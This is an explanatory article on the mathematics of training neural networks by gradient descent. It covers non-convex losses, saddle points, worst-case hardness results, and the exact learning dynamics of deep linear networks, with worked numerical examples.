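# Why gradient descent trains neural networks despite non-convexity, and what the mathematics of the optimiser leaves unexplained

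## How a network is trained, and why success was not guaranteed

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training a network means choosing weights that bring its outputs on a set of examples close to the desired outputs. The standard method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and repeatedly makes the small change that would reduce the error fastest. Variants of this method produce image classifiers, speech recognisers and large language models.

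No general theorem explains why gradient descent works. The error is a non-convex function of the weights, which means roughly that it can have several separate valleys. A method that only moves downhill can end in a poor one. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that fitting even a very small network is intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent usually does well. Simon, Kunin and colleagues write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that neural networks optimise and generalise better than the classical theories can guarantee or explain. Researchers have explained this success in a number of special cases, but understanding them requires some technical terms.

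### A small network and its loss

Take an input x, a list of d numbers. A two-layer network turns it into an output in three moves:

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

The matrix W₁ has k rows and d columns, so W₁x is a list of k numbers, one for each "hidden unit". The function σ acts on each number separately. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. W₂ combines the k results into the output. Without the nonlinear function σ, the two matrices would multiply out into one, and the network could represent only linear functions. Theorists study such networks anyway, since their training is still non-convex. Practical networks have many more layers and usually add a constant to each unit.

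Given n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, the squared loss is

L(W₁, W₂) = (1/2n) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

During training the examples stay fixed and the weights vary. The gradient ∇L collects the slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and one step of gradient descent changes all the weights at once:

W ← W − η∇L

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses the loss on a small subset of the examples, called a mini-batch, and the method is called stochastic gradient descent. An experimenter can record every quantity in this procedure, and the rules are explicit. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty of forming a theory to the complex interactions among the weights, the data and the learning rate.

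### Backpropagation

Computing the gradient is a matter of the chain rule from calculus. For a single example, run the network forwards and store the intermediate results: z = W₁x, then a = σ(z), then the output W₂a. Let e be the error, output minus desired output. The slopes for the second matrix are

∂L/∂W₂ = e aᵀ

so each weight's slope is the error at its output end times the signal at its input end. For the first matrix, pass the error backwards through W₂ and through the slope of σ,

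δ = (W₂ᵀe) ⊙ σ′(z)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and then apply the same rule: ∂L/∂W₁ = δxᵀ. In a deeper network the backward step repeats once per layer. One forward and one backward pass yield the slopes for all the weights, whereas nudging each weight separately would take at least one run of the network per weight.

Suppose a network has one hidden unit, weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, input x = 2 and target y = 3. The hidden unit gives 2, the output is 1, the error is −2 and the loss is 2. The slope for w₂ is −2 × 2 = −4. The error passed back to the hidden unit is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, so the slope for w₁ is −1 × 2 = −2. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the new weights are w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 0.9, the output rises to 2.16, and the loss falls to about 0.35.

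Backpropagation computes the gradient, but following the gradient may not lead to a useful solution. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made the method famous with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They wrote that its most obvious drawback is that the loss may have local minima, so gradient descent "is not guaranteed to find a global minimum". In their experience, a network very rarely got stuck in a poor local minimum, and only when it had just enough connections for the task. They suggested that adding a few more connections creates extra dimensions, which provide paths around the barriers. These remarks rested on experience with tiny networks (one had two hidden units and learned to recognise symmetric patterns of six binary inputs) rather than proof, but they anticipate much of the later theory.

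### What convexity guarantees

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The function x² is convex. In symbols, for any two settings of the weights u and v and any λ between 0 and 1,

L(λu + (1 − λ)v) ≤ λL(u) + (1 − λ)L(v)

A global minimum is a point with the lowest loss anywhere, as x = 0 is for x². A local minimum has the lowest loss in its neighbourhood. On a convex function every local minimum is global, and Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) give the full proof in *Mathematics of Data Science*. Suppose u is a local minimum and some other point v has lower loss. The straight line from the graph at u to the graph at v slopes downwards, and because the function is convex, the graph between them lies on or below that line. Points arbitrarily close to u therefore have lower loss than u, so u cannot be a local minimum.

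Convexity also makes the gradient far more informative. A differentiable convex function lies on or above all its tangents, so L(v) ≥ L(u) + ∇L(u)·(v − u) for every v. If the gradient at u is zero, the last term vanishes and L(v) ≥ L(u) everywhere, so u is a global minimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as local derivative information containing global information. Gradient descent can still be slow to reach a minimum, because it makes little progress along directions in which the function is nearly flat.

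A one-layer network, f(x) = Wx, has a convex squared loss, and fitting it is ordinary least-squares regression. Adding a second layer makes the loss non-convex. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call non-convexity an inevitable consequence of composing layers, and a network with two hidden units illustrates why. If its weights fit the data perfectly, swapping the two units leaves the function unchanged, so the swapped weights are also a global minimum. If the loss were convex, the point halfway between the two settings would be a global minimum too. But at that point the two units are identical, so the network is equivalent to one with a single hidden unit, which in general cannot fit the data.

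A zero gradient on a non-convex function does not show that gradient descent has found the global minimum. The function x⁴ − 2x² + x/2 has two local minima, one near x = −1.06 with value −1.51 and another near x = 0.93 with value −0.52. Gradient descent from x = 2 with small steps converges to the second, which is not the global minimum. The lecture slides *Optimization in Machine Learning* (Bach, 2025) summarise the theory for stochastic gradient descent as giving global guarantees for convex functions and local guarantees otherwise. They list local minima, plateaux and bad initialisation among the possible problems.

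### Saddles, curvature and spare weights

The gradient can also vanish at a saddle point, which is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. The origin is a saddle point of x² − y² because the function rises along x and falls along y. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is used to tell such points apart. For x² − y² it has 2 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the −2 means that y is a direction of escape. A saddle with at least one direction of negative second derivative is called a strict saddle. The function x² − y⁴ has a non-strict saddle at the origin, where its second derivative along y is zero. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, review results that gradient methods almost surely avoid strict saddles. Near a non-strict saddle, the loss can be so flat that someone may mistake the plateau for the end of training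 and stop too early.

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures the curvature in the most steeply curved direction. It limits how large the learning rate can be. For example, the function 5x² has sharpness 10. A step with η = 0.05 halves x, but a step with η = 0.3 turns x into −2x, so the iterates change sign and double in size at every step, even though the function is convex.

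Many proofs avoid this trouble by replacing gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit as the learning rate goes to zero. The weights then move continuously, with velocity −∇L. For the loss x², the path is x(t) = x(0)e^(−2t), which approaches the minimum without overshooting. A theorem about gradient flow applies to real training only to the extent that the steps are small enough.

A model is overparameterised if it has more weights than it needs to fit the training data exactly. The smallest example is a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with one training example, input (1, 1) and desired output 1. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits perfectly, so the global minima form a line.

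### The worst case

In 1988, Blum and Rivest proved a classic negative result in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*. They studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, and showed that deciding whether any weights classify every training example correctly is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for every instance of this problem would also give fast algorithms for the travelling salesman problem and thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Finding the weights is at least as hard as deciding whether they exist, so training this network is NP-hard.

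The proof converts a problem already known to be hard into a training set. The problem is set splitting, which requires dividing a collection of objects into two groups so that no listed subset falls entirely into one group. Blum and Rivest represent each object as a negative example and each listed subset as a positive example at the sum of its members' points. They place another positive example at the origin. Each hidden unit defines a plane in the input space. If one plane separates all the members of a listed subset from the origin, it also separates their sum, which is a positive example, and the classification fails. Weights that fit the data therefore provide a solution to the set-splitting problem. Six extra examples rule out other ways of using the output unit.

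The units in this theorem are thresholds that jump from one value to another. Their slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not train them. In *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) note that some authors cite Blum and Rivest for ReLU networks, but say they cannot see how hardness for ReLU networks would follow from that theorem. They prove that, with squared loss, finding the best fit is NP-hard even for a single ReLU. If a perfect fit exists, finding it is easy for one ReLU, through linear programming, but still NP-hard for two or more. For bounded weights and a fixed number of units, they also give an approximation algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the data but exponential in the inverse square of the allowed error.

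These theorems are all about the worst case. They show that every fast algorithm fails on some training sets, assuming, as nearly everyone does, that no fast algorithm solves NP-complete problems. The training sets in the proofs are encoded puzzles, which photographs and sentences need not resemble. The theorems also fix the network in advance, and Blum and Rivest stress that a different network or encoding might make a hard training set easy. For example, their three-unit network is still NP-hard to train with a different output rule. But a larger model, a single unit that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, can fit any data that this network can fit, and linear programming finds its weights quickly.

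However, a network can represent some functions exactly that gradient descent cannot learn in any reasonable time, such as the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) conclude that an explanation of successful training that would work for every target is insufficient, because it would cover these functions too. The explanation must therefore depend on something about the targets people care about. The absence of bad local minima is not enough either. For tree tensor networks, a simplified model that can represent parity, Furman and colleagues prove that every local minimum whose weights are as small as possible is global. Very flat saddle points can still obstruct learning.

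### Four questions about training

The first question is whether the weights converge to a fixed point during training. They do not when gradient descent is run on 5x² with too large a learning rate. Even when training succeeds in reducing the loss, the weights may not converge. Under gradient descent, the convex loss log(1 + e^(−w)) falls towards zero while w grows without bound.

Whether training reaches low loss is a separate question, as the descent into the shallower valley showed, and non-convexity makes it difficult to answer. Bach ends his slides with a version of this question as an open problem, asking why two reasonably wide hidden layers are enough to reach the global optimum robustly.

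An overparameterised model can have many solutions with zero loss, so reaching zero loss does not determine which one training has found. In the example with w₁ + w₂ = 1, the two weights always have equal slopes, so gradient descent never changes the difference between them. From (0, 0) it ends at (0.5, 0.5), the solution with the smallest weights. From (1, −1) it ends at (1.5, −0.5). The loss is zero at both endpoints, and the starting point and update rule determine which one training reaches. A method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias.

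The last issue is how the trained network behaves on inputs unlike the training data. This goes beyond generalisation, the usual goal, which Lavie and colleagues define as accurate prediction on new data from the same underlying distribution. If every training and test input has two equal coordinates, the models with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) give identical outputs on all of them, so the test cannot distinguish the two models. On the input (1, 0), the first outputs 0.5 and the second 1.5.

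## Multiplying two numbers: the smallest non-convex training problem

The smallest network with two layers has one input, one hidden unit and one output. Without the nonlinear function σ, its output is f(x) = bax, where a is the first layer's weight and b is the second's. Suppose there is a single training example, with input 1 and desired output 1. The squared loss is then

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

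Training this network means finding two numbers whose product is 1, yet the loss is already non-convex. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss 0, but their midpoint (0, 0) has loss ½. A convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

The two slopes are

∂L/∂a = (ab − 1)b and ∂L/∂b = (ab − 1)a

Both partial derivatives are zero at the origin and wherever ab = 1. The points where ab = 1 are the global minima. At the origin, the Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and −1 in the other two entries, so its eigenvalues are +1, in the direction (1, −1), and −1, in the direction (1, 1). The origin is therefore a strict saddle. The loss has no other critical points (points with zero gradient), so the origin is the only point to which gradient descent could converge without solving the problem.

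### Two starting points

The table follows gradient descent with η = 0.5 from two points that are equally far from the origin.

| Step | From (0.1, 0.1) | Loss | From (0.1, −0.1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.100, 0.100) | 0.490 | (0.100, −0.100) | 0.510 |
| 1 | (0.150, 0.150) | 0.478 | (0.050, −0.050) | 0.502 |
| 2 | (0.223, 0.223) | 0.452 | (0.025, −0.025) | 0.501 |
| 4 | (0.475, 0.475) | 0.300 | (0.006, −0.006) | 0.500 |
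| 6 | (0.845, 0.845) | 0.041 | (0.002, −0.002) | 0.500 |
| 8 | (0.998, 0.998) | 0.000 | (0.000, −0.000) | 0.500 |

The run from (0.1, 0.1) leaves the saddle and reaches (1, 1). The run from (0.1, −0.1) goes straight into the saddle and stays there with a loss of ½.

Adding and subtracting the two update rules explains the difference. Each step multiplies a + b by 1 + η(1 − ab) and a − b by 1 − η(1 − ab). Near the origin, with η = 0.5, a + b grows by half at every step and a − b halves. A sum of exactly zero stays zero, so the run from (0.1, −0.1) cannot escape. A run from (0.1, −0.099) starts with a sum of 0.001, which exceeds 1 within twenty steps.

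### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

Under gradient flow, the weights move according to

da/dt = (1 − ab)b and db/dt = (1 − ab)a

The rate of change of a² is 2a(1 − ab)b, and the rate of change of b² is 2b(1 − ab)a. These are equal, so a² − b² keeps its initial value throughout training. A matrix version of this law holds for larger linear networks.

The conservation law determines which solution the weights reach. From (0.1, 0.1), a² − b² is 0, and the flow ends at (1, 1). From (1, 0), a² − b² is 1, and the flow ends where ab = 1 and a² − b² = 1, at about (1.27, 0.79). Only points with a = b or a = −b can flow into the saddle at the origin, because a² − b² is zero there. The flow leaves the origin along the line a = b and approaches it along a = −b, so the starting points that lead to the saddle are exactly those with a = −b.

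The law holds only approximately in gradient descent. One step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(1 − ab)², which is very close to 1 when η is small, but a large learning rate can change a² − b² substantially.

### The strict-saddle theorem

A line has no area, so a random start in the plane has probability zero of landing on it. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) generalised this in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proving that gradient descent has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle under three conditions. The loss must be twice continuously differentiable, the starting point must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and the learning rate must be below 1/ℓ, where ℓ is a bound on how fast the gradient can change anywhere (a Lipschitz constant).

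The proof begins near the saddle, where one step multiplies the displacement along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by roughly 1 − ηλ. This factor is greater than 1 if λ is negative. The stable manifold theorem implies that the starting points from which gradient descent stays near the saddle forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so the surface has zero volume. In the two-number problem, this surface is the line a = −b.

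Any run that converges to the saddle must land on this surface after some number of steps, so Lee and colleagues work backwards and collect all the points that land on it after one step, two steps and so on. For example, with η = 0.5 the start (2, 1.5) moves in one step to (0.5, −0.5), which is on the bad line, and then converges to the saddle. All the points off the line that reach it in one step satisfy ab = 3, and this curve has no area either. If η is below 1/ℓ, one step is a smooth and invertible map, so the points that it sends to a zero-volume set also have zero volume. The collected points are a countable union of such sets, so they have zero volume in total.

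The 2016 theorem does not strictly apply to the two-number problem, because the second derivative of the loss with respect to a is b², which is unbounded, so the bound ℓ that the theorem requires does not exist. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2016) extended the theorem to some losses of this kind and to saddles that form a continuum. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers related algorithms such as coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time.

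The bound on the gradient turned out to be unnecessary. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, proved that gradient descent avoids the strict saddles of any twice continuously differentiable function for almost every learning rate. The proof has to deal with points where the step's matrix of derivatives, I − ηH with H the Hessian, is not invertible. At any given point, the determinant of this matrix is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so it vanishes for only finitely many learning rates. For almost every learning rate, the set of points where the matrix is not invertible therefore has zero volume.

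The word "almost" is needed. Musat and Boumal construct a smooth function that equals ½(x² − y²) near the origin and ½(x² + y²) at distances greater than 2. With η = 1, a single step takes every such distant point exactly to the origin, a strict saddle. Slightly changing the learning rate removes the problem.

ReLU networks need a further argument because their loss has kinks. In *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025) proved that for almost all learning rates, one gradient descent step never collapses a region of positive volume onto a set of zero volume. Their theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and attention layers with ReLU and most other common nonlinear functions. It also holds for mini-batches and for learning rates that change during training.

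This supplies the backwards half of the proof for realistic networks. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar note that the proof also requires showing that the saddles themselves have zero volume, which is harder for overparameterised networks. They expect their method to extend to networks with residual connections, which standard transformers use, but it does not yet cover recurrent networks. Kinks also affect the part of the proof near the saddle. Musat and Boumal cite work on functions that have a continuous gradient but no Hessian at some points. On some of these functions, gradient descent started anywhere in a region of positive volume converges to a critical point from which the loss falls quadratically in some direction.

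Even where it applies in full, the theorem covers only runs that converge, and it does not distinguish between good and bad local minima. On the function x⁴ − 2x² + x/2 from the previous section, gradient descent from x = 2 avoids every saddle and still ends in the shallower valley. The theorem is enough for the two-number problem because every local minimum there is global. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) uses the theorem in the same way. It first shows that, for its problem with two ReLU units, the relevant critical points other than the global minima are strict saddles. Saddle avoidance then implies that gradient flow from almost every start finds the two target weight vectors, in either order.

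### How long the escape takes

The theorem also does not limit how long gradient descent spends near a saddle. A single strict saddle usually causes little delay, because the displacement in the escape direction grows by a constant factor at each step. If the displacement starts at size δ, escape takes a number of steps proportional to ln(1/δ).

Gradient descent can take much longer to get past a sequence of saddles than a single one. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) constructed a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent passes near d saddles before it reaches a local minimum. While the weights are leaving the first saddle, the coordinate they need to leave the second one shrinks. The second escape therefore takes longer, and the remaining coordinates shrink for longer still. Suppose the escaping coordinate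 grows by half at each step and the others halve, as near the saddle of the two-number problem, and the first escape takes 10 steps. The second escape then takes about 27 steps and the third about 73, which makes about 111 steps for three saddles. Ten saddles take about 125,000.

Du and colleagues proved that, from a random start in a cube, gradient descent on their function stays far from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. The delay does not depend on an unlucky choice of initial weights. But the function is artificial, and the theorem does not show that training losses contain such sequences of saddle points. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, found that exponential delays are possible even with two variables.

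Adding noise fixes the problem. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) analysed a version of gradient descent that randomly nudges the weights when the gradient is small and it has not done so recently. They proved that this method finds a point with a tiny gradient and no strongly negative curvature, in a number of steps that grows with the dimension only as a power of its logarithm. On Du and colleagues' function, it reaches a local minimum in polynomial time.

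Randomly chosen mini-batches cannot replace this noise. In the two-number network, an example with input x and desired output y contributes the gradient (abx − y)x · (b, a). On the line b = −a, this vector points along the line whatever x and y are, so stochastic gradient descent that starts on the line never leaves it. Lee and colleagues note more generally that results of this kind need noise in every direction, which mini-batches often do not provide. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) therefore adds separate noise to stochastic gradient descent to get comparable guarantees.

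### A third factor

With a third layer, the loss becomes ½(abc − 1)², and the slope for a is (abc − 1)bc. Every term in the second derivatives has at least one weight as a factor, so they are all zero at the origin. The origin is still a saddle, because the loss falls towards (1, 1, 1) and rises towards (−1, −1, −1), but it is not a strict one, so the strict-saddle theorem does not apply. Jin and colleagues' guarantee does not help either, because any point with zero gradient and no negative curvature counts as a successful end point, including the origin, where the loss is ½.

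Gradient descent can converge to a non-strict saddle from a whole region of starting points. On the function x³ with a learning rate of ⅓, every start between 0 and 1 converges to the saddle at 0, although the function decreases without limit for x < 0. This does not happen in the three-factor problem under gradient flow, because a² − b² and b² − c² stay constant. Only starts with a² = b² = c² can therefore reach the origin, and these form four lines.

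The difficulty is the time it takes to leave. If all the weights start at the same small positive value ε, they stay equal, and their common value z follows

- dz/dt = z(1 − z²) with two factors,
- dz/dt = z²(1 − z³) with three factors.

For small z, the two-factor equation is close to dz/dt = z, so z grows exponentially and escape takes about ln(1/ε). The three-factor equation is close to dz/dt = z², so 1/z falls at a constant rate of 1 and escape takes about 1/ε. At ε = 0.01 these estimates are 4.6 and 100. In the exact solutions, z reaches ½ after 4.1 units of time with two factors and 98 with three, or roughly 40 and 980 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Starting from ε = 0.001 raises the exact times to 6.4 and 998.

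Wendin and Altafini give the equation for any number of factors h, which for a target of 1 is dz/dt = z^(h−1)(1 − z^h). The escape time is then of order 1/ε^(h−2). With five factors and ε = 0.01, escape takes about 330,000 units of time.

*Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) studies standard random initialisations, which are more usual than tiny equal weights. In one of them, each of k weights comes from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the weights are Gaussian, their average size is below 0.8, so the average size of a product of fifty is below 0.00002. The slope for each weight has the product of all the others as a factor, so nearly all the slopes are tiny. Shamir proved that gradient descent takes a number of steps exponential in k to bring the product to a target such as −1, except with exponentially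 small probability.

Starting every weight near 1 does not help with a target of −1, because the product has to change sign and so some weight must pass through zero. The weights first shrink together, and once they are all around ¾, their product is about (¾)^k and the slope is almost zero. Eventually one weight becomes negative and the others start to grow again, but this takes time exponential in k.

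Shamir also tested products of 25 × 25 matrices with up to eight factors. For a target of minus the identity matrix, training time again appeared to grow exponentially under two of three random initialisations, but not under the third, which started near the identity with larger random variations. Further experiments suggested that exponential delays are not particularly common. Shamir's explanation is that a single number must pass through zero to change sign, whereas a matrix can usually go around any particular point. He concludes that the results are an obstacle to general proofs for deep linear networks but do not show that such networks are untrainable.

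### Do high dimensions remove bad local minima?

A popular explanation of successful training does not use these details. A critical point is a minimum if all its curvatures are positive, and a saddle or a maximum if even one is negative. Suppose each of the N curvatures is independently positive or negative with equal probability. With N = 20, only about one critical point in a million would be a local minimum. With billions of weights there would be practically none, and gradient descent could always find a way down.

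Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) make a similar argument in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, but they do not treat the curvatures as fair coins. They rely on *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* (Bray and Dean, 2007), which studies random Gaussian functions, smooth functions with randomly drawn, correlated values. At a critical point of such a function, the eigenvalues of the Hessian follow a semicircular distribution whose centre depends on the height of the point. At high points, many eigenvalues are negative. At lower points, the semicircle shifts towards positive values, and below a threshold almost all critical points are minima rather than saddles. Dauphin and colleagues conclude that local minima with a loss far above the global minimum are exponentially rare.

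That conclusion requires the training loss to behave like a random Gaussian function. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling the loss as a spin glass, a random model from the physics of disordered magnets. But a training loss is a specific function of the training data, and high dimension alone does not make it random.

For example, the sum of x⁴ − 2x² + x/2 over twenty variables has 3²⁰ critical points (about 3.5 billion), because each term has three, two of which are minima. Of the sum's critical points, 99.97% are not minima, and these all have a direction of strictly negative curvature. But the sum also has about a million local minima, only one of which is global. If every variable starts at a random value between −2 and 2, gradient descent with small steps finds the global minimum in about three runs in a million.

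The example also shows why the number of critical points is a poor predictor of where training ends. By the strict-saddle theorem, almost no starting points lead to strict saddles, however many of them there are. The useful quantity is how much of the space leads to each minimum.

Dauphin and colleagues tested their conclusion on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, using Newton's method to search for critical points. The critical points with higher loss had a larger fraction of negative curvatures, as the theory predicts. However, the eigenvalues did not quite follow the semicircle, and many were close to zero.

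*Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) casts doubt on whether such searches find critical points. Newton's method can also stop where the gradient is not zero but lies in a direction without curvature. On a linear network, whose critical points are known exactly, the search worked if it continued until the gradient was extremely small, but stopping it early gave a misleading relationship between loss and curvature. On a nonlinear network of the same size, the runs did not show the rapid final convergence expected near a critical point, but the places where they stopped still produced a plot much like the one Dauphin and colleagues had reported.

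Other experiments by Dauphin and colleagues support a more modest claim, that training can stall at a point that is not a local minimum. Stochastic gradient descent on a network with seven hidden layers got stuck at an error of 1.0. When they switched to a method that divides each step by the absolute size of the curvature, the error fell to 0.57. This suggests a plateau but does not establish a saddle, because the same method would also speed up progress along a long, gently sloping valley.

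The high-dimension argument also doesn't depend on the training data. If it were enough to explain successful training, it would apply equally to the parity functions that gradient descent cannot learn in reasonable time. Bad local minima do exist in real training losses, and Frye and colleagues cite theoretical work that finds them for almost all neural networks.

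## Networks made only of matrix multiplications

Replacing the two numbers a and b with matrices, and allowing more than two of them, gives the deep linear network. With L layers it computes

f(x) = W_L W_{L−1} ⋯ W₁ x

Each W is a matrix of weights, and no nonlinear function is applied between the matrices. As with two layers, they multiply into a single matrix W, so depth adds no new functions. If a hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output (a bottleneck), the network can represent fewer functions, because the rank of W cannot exceed the width of that layer.

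The loss is still non-convex in the weights, as it was for two numbers. But it is convex in any single matrix when the others are fixed, because the output is then linear in that matrix.

Much of the theory assumes whitened inputs, which means that someone has rotated and rescaled them so that (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ is the identity matrix. Apart from a constant, the squared loss is then

loss = ½‖W_L ⋯ W₁ − Φ‖², where Φ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ

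Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Training depends on the data only through the target matrix Φ, and the task is to find matrices whose product is Φ. If all the matrices are 1 × 1 and Φ = 1, this is the problem from the previous section.

### Singular values

Any matrix is a sum of simple components:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular input directions and u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular output directions, all of length 1. The matrix turns each vᵢ into uᵢ multiplied by a factor sᵢ. These factors are the singular values, which are never negative, and the rank of the matrix is the number of them that are not zero.

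Suppose the target Φ is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. The component of strength 3 has 1.5 in every entry. The component of strength 1 has 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. The closest rank-one matrix to Φ is the stronger component alone, and its loss is ½ × 1² = ½.

### Every local minimum is global

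Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum of the squared loss of a two-layer linear network is global. They assumed that the input and output have the same size, that the hidden layer is narrower, and that certain matrices computed from the data are invertible with distinct eigenvalues. They conjectured the same for deeper networks. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved it for any number of layers of any width. He assumed that the output is no larger than the input, that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank (the columns of X and Y are the training inputs and outputs), and that the matrix YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ has distinct eigenvalues. He also proved that every critical point other than a global minimum is a saddle.

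The two-layer case with whitened inputs and a hidden layer at least as wide as the output has a short proof. Let E = W₂W₁ − Φ be the error. The slopes are

∂loss/∂W₁ = W₂ᵀE and ∂loss/∂W₂ = EW₁ᵀ

Suppose that both are zero but E is not. Since W₂ᵀE = 0, there are output directions that W₂ cannot produce. W₂ therefore has less than full rank, and some direction h among the hidden units, of length 1, satisfies W₂h = 0. This direction is spare, and the network can use it to repair part of the error. Let σuvᵀ be the strongest component of E. Add −βhvᵀ to W₁ and αuhᵀ to W₂, where α and β are small positive numbers. The loss changes by

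−αβσ + ½α²‖hᵀW₁ − βvᵀ‖²

If α is much smaller than β, the first term dominates and the loss falls. Points with lower loss therefore lie arbitrarily close to the critical point, so it is not a local minimum. Every local minimum has E = 0.

With a bottleneck the error cannot reach zero, so the proof compares components instead. For the example target and a single hidden unit, the product at a critical point is either zero, the component of strength 1 or the component of strength 3, with losses of 5, 4.5 and 0.5 respectively. Only the last is a minimum, because at the other two, gradually rotating the hidden unit towards the stronger component lowers the loss.

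For deeper networks, Kawaguchi first treats critical points at which the product W_{L−1} ⋯ W₂ of the middle matrices has the highest rank that the widths allow. At these points, the Hessian is enough to show that any local minimum is global. At the other candidates for local minima, he shows that arbitrarily small changes to the weights can raise the product to this rank without changing the loss. If the original point is a local minimum, a close enough point with the same loss is also a local minimum. That nearby point must be global because its product has the highest rank, so the original point is global too.

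*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) proves that all local minima are global for any convex differentiable loss on the output, not just the squared loss. Wendin and Altafini give the condition for this as the absence of bottlenecks. If the convex loss has kinks, a deep linear network can have local minima that are not global.

The theorem does not rule out saddles. In the two-layer proof, the repair changes two matrices, so its effect on the loss is second-order and appears in the Hessian. Under Kawaguchi's assumptions, all saddles of a two-layer network are strict. When all three layers of a three-layer network are zero, opening a path from v to u requires changing three matrices, and the effect is third-order. The Hessian is zero there, as it was at the origin of the three-factor problem. If the middle matrix is the identity and only the outer two are zero, changing those two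 is enough, and the saddle is strict. Kawaguchi's theorem gives the general result that non-strict saddles occur only where the product of the middle matrices has lost rank.

The strict-saddle theorem therefore completes the argument for two layers but not for three or more. Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018) conclude in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* that the shape of the loss alone is not enough to prove convergence for deep networks. They and others instead analyse the path the weights take during training.

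### One component at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found starting points from which the whole path has a formula. Take two layers, whitened inputs and gradient flow, and let time t count gradient descent steps, with τ = 1/η. For one component of Φ, with strength s, let a be the weight from its input direction v into the hidden layer and b the weight from there to its output direction u. If each component uses its own direction among the hidden units, the components do not affect each other, and

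τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

This is the two-number problem with target s, solved separately for each component. If a and b start equal, they stay equal. The learned strength u = ab (a number, unlike the direction u) then changes at the rate a·db/dt + b·da/dt, and since a² = b² = u,

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Integrating this from a starting strength u₀ gives the time to reach any strength u:

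t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

A component is half learned (u = s/2) at t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀). Starting from u₀ = 0.001, this takes (τ/6) ln 2999 ≈ 1.33τ for s = 3 and (τ/2) ln 999 ≈ 3.45τ for s = 1, or about 133 and 345 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. The table shows both components of the example target over time.

| Time | Learned strength (target 3) | Learned strength (target 1) | Loss |
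|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 1τ | 0.356 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 1.5τ | 2.190 | 0.020 | 0.81 |
| 2τ | 2.946 | 0.052 | 0.45 |
| 3τ | 3.000 | 0.288 | 0.25 |
| 4τ | 3.000 | 0.749 | 0.03 |
| 5τ | 3.000 | 0.957 | 0.00 |

While u is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, but the loss hardly changes. Then u rises quickly and levels off at s. The rise from 10% to 90% of the final strength takes (τ/2s) ln 81, which is 0.73τ for the strong component and 2.2τ for the weak one. The starting strength affects only the wait before this rise.

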